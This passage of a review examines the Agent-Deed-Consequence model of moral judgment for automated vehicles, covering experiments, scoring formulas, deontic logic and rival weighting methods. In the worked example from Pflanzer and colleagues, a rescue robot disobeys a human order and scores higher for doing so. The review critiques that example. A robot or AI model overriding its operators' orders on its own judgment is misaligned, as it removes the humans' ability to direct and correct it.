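The effects of the agent and the deed also reinforced each other. The bad driver who broke the rule scored 2.87, the good driver who broke it 4.59, the bad driver who obeyed it 4.67, and the good driver who obeyed it 7.77. If the two effects had just added up, the last figure would have been about 6.4. People seem to give extra credit when a good person does the right thing.

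Pflanzer and colleagues found no sign that a participant's moral theory changed the weight of any component. Dubljević cited this result in NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?*, saying, "That means we can generalize the findings." He also said that philosophers of every school "all reached the same conclusions", although the paper reports that philosophers' judgments varied more within the schools than between them.

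The test for such differences was also weak. A statistical procedure sorted participants into three groups by their questionnaire answers, and classed only 37 as deontologists. The 159 "virtue ethicists" scored higher on deontology than the deontologists and higher on utilitarianism than the utilitarians, so they seem to have agreed with most of the questionnaire rather than followed one theory. Finding no difference between these groups is therefore little evidence that deontologists and utilitarians judge drivers alike.

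Even a convincing result would have applied mainly to North American philosophers answering in English about minor incidents. Dubljević described the state of the research more accurately when he went on to say that the next step was to test broader populations in several languages to see how far the approach generalises.

### Text, video and an immersive room

The two studies that Cecchini and colleagues published in September 2026 make generalising look harder. For Study 1, they invited nearly 4,000 scholars who had submitted work to a bioethics journal, and kept 457 respondents after removing incomplete, careless and suspected automated responses. These ethicists judged slightly adapted versions of the school run and the trip with the cat. About half read the stories, and the rest watched them as computer-generated video clips.

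The driver's character had by far the largest overall effect. Good drivers averaged 5.49 and bad drivers 3.10, a difference of 1.21 standard deviations (d = 1.21). Avoiding a collision had a medium effect (d = 0.53). Obeying the rule made no significant difference overall, but only because it had opposite effects in video and text. In video, drivers who obeyed the rule scored 4.94 and those who broke it 3.28. Readers of the text version preferred drivers who broke the rule, scoring them 5.17 compared with 3.79 for those who obeyed it.

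A year earlier, philosophers who read almost the same stories had rated rule-keeping 2.7 points higher. Cecchini and colleagues say they have no compelling explanation for this reversal, but suggest that readers may have seen minor infractions as breaches of convention and not as moral wrongs. That could explain why the deed made no difference, but not why people preferred the infraction. The researchers also suggest that readers imagined circumstances that justified the infraction, but the 2025 participants could have done the same. Until someone repeats the text condition, neither result is a safe basis for deciding how much a car should value rule-keeping.

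The effect of the outcome also depended on the format. Readers rated drivers who avoided a collision 1.97 points higher than those who did not, while for viewers the difference was 0.13 points. Cecchini and colleagues suspect that the opening scenes of cruelty were so striking that viewers overlooked the collision.

In Study 2, 146 students at a large public university watched scenes on a 360-degree screen in groups of up to 25. Each judged 15 clips from five stories. The new stories involved a cow on the road to a maternity ward, an ambulance on a narrow mountain road, and a fire marshal dealing with a riot. This time all three components had significant effects in the predicted direction. In the students' personal ratings, a good driver added 3.27 points, obeying the rule added 0.88, and a good outcome added 0.73.

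Cecchini and colleagues find it encouraging that the results fit the model better as the scenes become more realistic. But Study 2 also had different participants, more stories and more ratings per person, any of which could have made the effects easier to detect. In Study 1, where the groups differed mainly in format, switching from text to video made the expected effect of the deed appear but that of the outcome disappear.

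The 2026 paper has better evidence than the 2025 one that moral theory makes little difference in ordinary traffic. In Study 1, the three groups were of similar size, and theory did not significantly change any component's effect. In Study 2, a Bayesian comparison favoured the model without such differences by about 63 to 1. Oddly, students with deontological leanings rated rule-breaking scenes slightly higher than rule-keeping ones. The selection of scenes may explain this, because the researchers left out the all-good and all-bad versions, so two of every three rule-keeping versions had a bad driver, compared with one of every three rule-breaking versions.

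This convergence applies only to minor incidents. Cecchini and colleagues leave open whether it would hold in high-stakes situations, where the 2018 participants' preferences did affect their judgments.

### What a car could do with the weights

Study 2 comes closest to supplying the weights that Dubljević wanted for vehicles. As an illustration, suppose that the three effects simply add up, which the earlier experiments contradict. The midpoint between good and bad ratings is about 5.44 for every component. With a, d and c equal to +1 or −1, the predicted personal rating is

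5.44 + (3.27a + 0.88d + 0.73c) / 2.

A good driver who breaks a rule without causing harm scores 5.44 + (3.27 − 0.88 + 0.73) / 2, or about 7.0. A bad driver who obeys the rule without causing harm scores about 4.6. Character has a larger effect than deed and consequence combined, so a good driver always scores higher than a bad one.

These scores measure what observers think of a driver, and it is not obvious how a car should use them. For example, a car should not give less room to an abusive parent who has stopped correctly at a light, especially when the child is in the back seat.

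The weights are no more helpful when the car chooses its own actions. If its character is the same whichever option it takes, a cancels out and only the deed and the consequence matter. Suppose breaking a rule would reduce the chance of a minor collision by q. The expected score would rise by 0.73q for the consequence and fall by 0.88 for the deed. Since q cannot exceed 1, the car would never break the rule, even to prevent a collision that was otherwise certain. The gap between 0.88 and 0.73 is too small to rely on, but equal weights would hardly give the car the flexibility that was supposed to be the model's advantage over rigid rules.

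With the hijacking weights instead, the car would break a rule only if this reduced the chance of deaths by at least about 50 percentage points. Few people would want a car to stay in its lane when crossing the line would prevent a 40% chance of killing someone. The weight for the deed came from a story in which the bad deed was crippling a man, which is much worse than crossing a line.

The weights also change from one experiment to the next. All the figures below are differences in average ratings on the same ten-point scale.

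| Experiment | Agent | Deed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubljević and colleagues, syphilis, first experiment | 1.86 | 4.44 | 0.55 |
| Dubljević and colleagues, syphilis, second experiment | 2.05 | 4.17 | 1.21 |
| Dubljević and colleagues, hijacking | 0.50 | 1.46 | 2.93 |
| Pflanzer and colleagues, traffic, text | 2.07 | 2.73 | 1.08 |
| Cecchini and colleagues, traffic, text | 1.06 | −1.37 | 1.97 |
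| Cecchini and colleagues, traffic, video | 3.72 | 1.66 | 0.13 |
| Cecchini and colleagues, traffic, immersive | 3.27 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

Each component ranks first in at least two rows. Pflanzer and colleagues suggest that designers give every component a weight and a value between 0 and 1, but a designer following this advice would first have to decide which experiment to rely on. The designer would also have to choose between two sets of student ratings, because what the students accepted personally differed from what they thought was acceptable for society.

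### Character that a car cannot see

The large effect of character in the 2026 study depends on how the researchers portrayed character. The bad drivers were an abusive parent and a man violent towards a dog, and Cecchini and colleagues acknowledge that such strong cues may have exaggerated the agent's influence. Cruelty is also a deed, and some participants may have included the man's treatment of the dog when they rated how acceptable "what the man did in the situation" was. If so, part of the agent effect is the effect of a second bad deed.

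A car's sensors would not detect any of this. The 2023 paper listed four things that a car could use instead: the type of vehicle, such as an ambulance or a car reported stolen; the driver's accident record; the ethical settings another automated car announces; and driving style. Cecchini and colleagues preferred driving style for privacy reasons, but noted that it can mislead. People do infer character from conduct. In *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame* (2017), participants rated agents as more or less kind and trustworthy according to their choices. But the 2025 and 2026 experiments did not isolate driving style, so the weight people gave to cruelty may not apply to weaving or hard braking.

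The drivers in the vignettes were also human. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that an automated car could show good character through gentle braking or courtesy at junctions. This applies the findings more modestly than using them to judge other drivers, but the experiments did not test whether people would see such a car as kind or merely as well designed.

Participants judged the drivers as observers who already knew the outcome. Pflanzer and colleagues point out that a car has to act on risks before the outcome is known, and that knowing it can make an unlucky driver seem more reckless than a lucky one who took the same risk. They defend using observers' judgments because the public and regulators will also judge automated cars from outside. That is a good reason to use them when studying public acceptance, but people may choose differently when they are driving.

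The samples were also mostly Western and highly educated. Cecchini and colleagues did not record whether participants held a driving licence, how often they drove or how well they knew local traffic rules, any of which could affect how they judged a rolling stop. They propose that future studies use driving simulators, in which participants would make the decisions themselves or ride as passengers in a car programmed with the ADC model.

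## Later designs and other researchers' responses

A car programmed with the ADC model would need definite inputs and a rule for combining them. The 2020 paper gave rough versions of the inputs but no general rule. Dubljević and various co-authors have since worked on both. A group in the Netherlands has developed a rival method and estimated its weights from people's choices.

### The car's own character

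In *Moral Complexity in Traffic*, Cecchini and Dubljević (2025) recast the three components as driving style (A), compliance with traffic rules (D) and distribution of risk (C), and suggest separate ethical settings for each. For example, a style setting might determine how readily the car lets others merge, a compliance setting might determine whether it may ever cross a solid line, and a risk setting might limit how much danger it may shift from its passengers to a cyclist.

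The new consequence component suits ordinary driving better than the old one, which limited the number of people hurt in a collision. Most manoeuvres hurt nobody, but nearly all spread small risks among people. For instance, a car that leaves a cyclist more room moves closer to oncoming traffic.

The agent component changes more, because it now describes the car itself instead of other road users. Cecchini and colleagues include the car's goals as well as its driving style. A manufacturer can control both, whereas it could only guess at another road user's character. All three components now describe the same driver, as they do in the psychological model. Since a car can carry out one manoeuvre more considerately than another, A no longer has to be the same for every option.

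If A means the car's own driving style, the model can no longer use A to account for the attackers' malice in the truck attack. That malice has to be considered somewhere else, perhaps as a reason to let the attackers bear more of the risk. Driving style also overlaps with the other two components, because people value gentle braking partly for its safety, so a designer would have to avoid counting the same benefit twice.

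Separate settings make conflicts easier to see, but the vehicle still needs a way to resolve them. For example, when a car is behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line, a considerate driving style and a fair distribution of risk both favour passing with plenty of room, but the rule against crossing the line forbids it. Dubljević's group has published two formal versions of the model that are relevant to such conflicts, though it developed both mainly for other machines.

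### A weighted sum

Pflanzer and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics in Human-AI Teaming*, considered robots and software that work alongside people. Their formula is

M = (A × W_A) + (D × W_D) + (C × W_C), with W_A + W_D + W_C = 1.

The machine scores each component of a proposed action from 1 to 5, and a programmer or user sets the weights. The best option is the one whose moral value, M, is closest to 5.

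Their example is a robot searching a collapsed building. It finds a conscious person with a trapped leg and an unconscious person with a head wound. Two more survivors, whom the robot has not detected, lie deeper in the wreckage.

| What the robot does | A | D | C | M, weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | M, weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amputates without consent and takes both people out | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
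| Amputates with consent and obeys an order to take both out | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Amputates with consent, disobeys the order and saves all four | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4.4 | 4.6 |

The deed scores 4 in every row. Amputating a conscious person's leg without asking therefore counts as no worse a deed than amputating it with consent. Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are arbitrary and that they provide no scale, which is a serious gap because the result here depends mostly on the scores. With these scores, disobedience scores higher than obedience whenever W_C is more than half of W_A, so quite different weights would produce the same result.

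The third row also relies on hindsight. If searching further saves everyone with probability p and otherwise kills everyone, and the second outcome has a C of 1, the expected C is 1 + 4p. The robot should then disobey only if p exceeds about 0.69 with the first set of weights, or about 0.58 with the second. Pflanzer and colleagues say that a machine would have to predict consequences probabilistically, but their worked example omits this step.

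The text accompanying the formula describes a different model, in which a judgment is negative if some or all of the components are negative. Under that model, breaking a traffic rule to save a life would be wrong. The formula allows good scores to compensate for a bad one, as Dubljević intended in the 2020 paper. But it has no term for the interactions found in the experiments, and no minimum score below which an action is forbidden however good its results.

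The formula can only evaluate options it is given. This matters less for a car than for a rescue robot, because driving software commonly generates several possible paths and scores each one. The paper's other safeguard, keeping a human available to settle ethical questions, is harder to transfer to cars because a passenger cannot do that in the half-second before a collision.

### Obligations and permissions

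In October 2025 Daniel Shussett and Dubljević published a version of the model for smart cities, which use sensors and software to run services such as traffic signals. It uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In the standard notation, O(p) means that p is obligatory and P(p) that it is permitted. The two are linked, since p is permitted exactly when its opposite is not obligatory:

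P(p) = ¬O(¬p).

NC State's *How to Make ‘Smart City’ Technologies Behave Ethically* gives the example of an ambulance that approaches a traffic light with its emergency lights flashing. The system should treat this as a legitimate request for priority. If an ordinary driver puts flashing lights on the roof to get through faster, the system should refuse. One simple way to write this, using the standard notation, is to let e stand for a genuine emergency request, f for a fake one and g for giving the vehicle a green light:

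e → O(g)

f → O(¬g)

These rules are easy to read and check, which is the attraction of logic over a trained network. But they assume the car already knows whether the request is genuine, which is the hard question. Flashing lights look the same either way. An encrypted signal that only ambulances could send would help far more than a theory of moral judgment, though it would not reveal an ambulance crew using the lights without an emergency.

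Suppose that a pedestrian has fallen on the crossing in the ambulance's path. Let h stand for this and add the rule h → O(¬g). If the ambulance is genuine, the system must both give it a green light and not give it one, which is a contradiction in standard deontic logic. A programmer can remove the contradiction by ranking the rules or by restricting the first to cases without h, but the logic does not determine the ranking. The weighted sum, by contrast, always produces an answer, but it can let any consideration outweigh any other.

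In this example, the agent component also applies to another road user, as it did in 2020, because the legitimacy of the request depends on who is making it and why. Within one year, Dubljević's group used A for both the machine's own conduct and other people's. A car might need both, but they are different quantities and would need different symbols.

Shussett told NC State that the model could address "the full scope of ethical questions" that smart cities raise, but that claim is too strong. In the same article, Dubljević mentions the question of who decides how far a city may track people, and a formula cannot give anyone that authority.

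### A longer list of attributes

Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) make the most direct outside criticism in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*. They call the ADC model "a valuable starting point" but say that it is often not detailed enough to specify what belongs within each component. The criticism is fair, because "consequence" could cover a death, a broken wrist, a dented door or a late arrival, and a car needs a way to compare them.

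Their alternative is augmented utilitarianism, which Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester introduced in 2019. Despite the name, it is meant to draw on virtue ethics and deontology as well as consequences. In its simplest form, a car would rate each possible state of the world x with an ethical goal function:

U(x) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(Aᵢ(x)).

Here Aᵢ(x) is the level of one attribute, such as physical harm, uᵢ converts that level into a utility, and wᵢ is the attribute's weight. The A in this formula does not stand for "agent". If the only attributes are agent, deed and consequence, and each utility equals the score, the function becomes the 2022 ADC formula. The two approaches therefore differ more in their inputs than in their mathematics.

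To find the attributes, Gros and colleagues adapted a list from biomedical ethics and asked 100 people under 35 on a university campus to judge it. The participants read traffic scenarios in life-threatening and ordinary versions and rated the relevance of each attribute from 1 to 5. In one scenario, an empty car with failed brakes approaches a cashier and a lawyer on a crossing. The paper lists 11 initial attributes, which are the specific features used to build the scenarios, such as profession or disability, but the results cover ten broader attributes.

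Four of the ten differed clearly between the two kinds of situation:

| Attribute | Life-threatening | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Preserving the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |

This supports Dubljević's view that a car should treat high and low stakes differently. It also suggests that people care more about the law in ordinary traffic, the setting in which the stalled truck example was supposed to show the value of bending the law. Only about half of the participants thought the original list was complete, and Gros and colleagues added environmental harm and energy efficiency based on participants' suggestions.

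A function that uses more attributes may count the same trait more than once. In this classification, a person's age can affect perceived vulnerability, social status and "fair innings", the idea that everyone should have the chance to live a certain number of years. Adding up all three could count a child's age three times. Germany's ethics commission would not let a car consider age at all. Gros and colleagues included controversial attributes to test them, and leave the final choice to legislators.

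The list also includes little about virtue. Its entries for the car as agent are arrival time, repair costs and now energy use. But it can account sensibly for the truck attackers, because the attributes it lists for people the car might hit include their responsibility for creating a danger. That attribute does much of what the "enemy" tag was meant to do, and it can vary in degree.

Ratings of relevance are not weights. Someone who gives harm a 4 and legality a 2 has not said how much extra harm would justify breaking the law. Gros, Kester and colleagues, in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (December 2025), therefore asked 89 Dutch university students to make choices. Each saw 24 scenarios describing possible actions by a car in terms of six attributes. The researchers then fitted a multinomial logit model, in which the probability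 of choosing option j is

e^(Uⱼ) / Σₖ e^(Uₖ).

In the model, students are more likely to choose options with higher utility, and the fitting procedure finds the weights that make the students' choices most probable. The model correctly predicted, on average, 63.8% of the choices held back from the fitting.

That leaves more than a third of the choices wrong, and a single set of weights hides disagreement between students. Still, this method suits a car better than the ADC vignettes do, because it measures trade-offs between actions instead of approval of a driver. But it returns to forced choices in unavoidable dilemmas, the format that Dubljević's group wanted to leave behind.

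The two groups also differ over what kind of theory the ADC model is. The abstract of the 2020 paper describes it as a "promising descriptive and normative account", meaning that it covers both how people judge and how they should. Gros and colleagues classed it as non-normative, like augmented utilitarianism, in their first 2025 paper, but listed both among normative frameworks in their December paper. The classification matters because, if the model is purely descriptive, someone still has to decide that a car should follow it. Under augmented utilitarianism, a legislature or similar body makes this decision. It appoints people to represent society's values and revises the function as those values change.

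### What to write and what to learn

The Dutch group also argues more fully for the kind of hybrid that Dubljević endorsed in a sentence and a footnote. In *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024) compare symbolic systems, which are built on explicit rules and models, with deep learning. They argue that deep learning adapts poorly to unfamiliar situations, that its decisions are hard to explain, and that people have no direct way to correct its values. Symbolic systems are easier to control but process large amounts of raw sensor data inefficiently.

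Their main example is GAIA-1, a model from the British company Wayve with more than nine billion parameters, trained on 4,700 hours of driving in London. It is an awkward choice because GAIA-1 generates video of driving scenes, and a system that steers a car could have different faults. The claim about unfamiliar situations concerns the networks of 2024, and newer ones generalise better. The argument about control has held up better, because an engineer cannot look inside a network, however well it drives, and find one number that sets how much legality matters.

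Gros and colleagues recommend combining learned and symbolic models under a symbolic goal function. This answers a question the 2020 paper left open: which part of the hybrid should be written by people. Learned software could recognise a cyclist and predict the cyclist's path, and a published function could rank the car's options. An ADC formula could serve as that function.

The function's inputs could still be opaque, as in the 2020 hybrid. This arrangement suits predicted impact speed, which engineers can check against a crash test, better than it suits character, for which they have no comparable test.

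### When experts would bend the rules

*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence on the part of the proposal that concerns everyday driving. The researchers interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry. The specialists watched a clip of an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Double yellow lines forbid overtaking and there is no safe passing zone in sight, but the opposite lane is empty.

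The experts consistently put safety first and treated compliance with traffic rules as more flexible, depending on context. They also considered efficiency, comfort and public acceptance. Based on these answers, Suryana and colleagues propose that a car may depart from a rule, within limits, when strict obedience would undermine important values and the departure is well justified.

This supports Dubljević's view that a car should sometimes cross the line, and the case closely resembles the stalled truck. It gives less support to the ADC model in particular, because the experts' reasons were about safety, rules and practical benefits, and the car does not have to know whether the cyclist is a good person. Suryana and colleagues rely on a different theory, meaningful human control, which requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the people involved.

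Putting safety first also differs from adding up weighted scores. Let t be the time saved by overtaking and r the added risk. A weighted sum favours overtaking whenever w_t·t > w_r·r, so a long enough delay could justify almost any risk. A safety-first car would first reject every option above a fixed level of risk and then compare only the rest. That limit would have to allow some added risk, because overtaking always adds a little, but the passenger's meeting could not justify exceeding it.

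### Uptake and testing

The model has also attracted interest in medicine. In *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation for Integrating Ethics into AI*, Lozano (2026) discusses software that helps doctors make clinical decisions. The paper compares the ADC model with rationalist models, in which people reason step by step towards a moral judgment, and intuitionist models, in which they react first and find reasons later. Lozano concludes that the ADC model surpasses both "in many respects", mainly because it covers the person, the act and the outcome together.

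The empirical support Lozano cites for this comes from Dubljević and colleagues, so it is more an endorsement than a new test. Lozano also insists that the model is descriptive and cannot make a decision legitimate by itself. To address this, Lozano proposes discourse ethics, a tradition associated with Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas, in which the test of a decision is whether the people affected could accept it after open discussion. A doctor and a patient can sometimes have that discussion before treatment, but for a car it would have to happen much earlier, when people choose the settings and weights.

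None of these papers reports running an ADC algorithm in a vehicle or driving simulator. Five years after Dubljević called for simulator tests, Shussett still described simulations across several technologies as the next step, with real-world trials to follow if the model behaved consistently and predictably. Although the Dutch function has fitted weights, Gros and colleagues say it also needs checking against realistic simulations or real behaviour.
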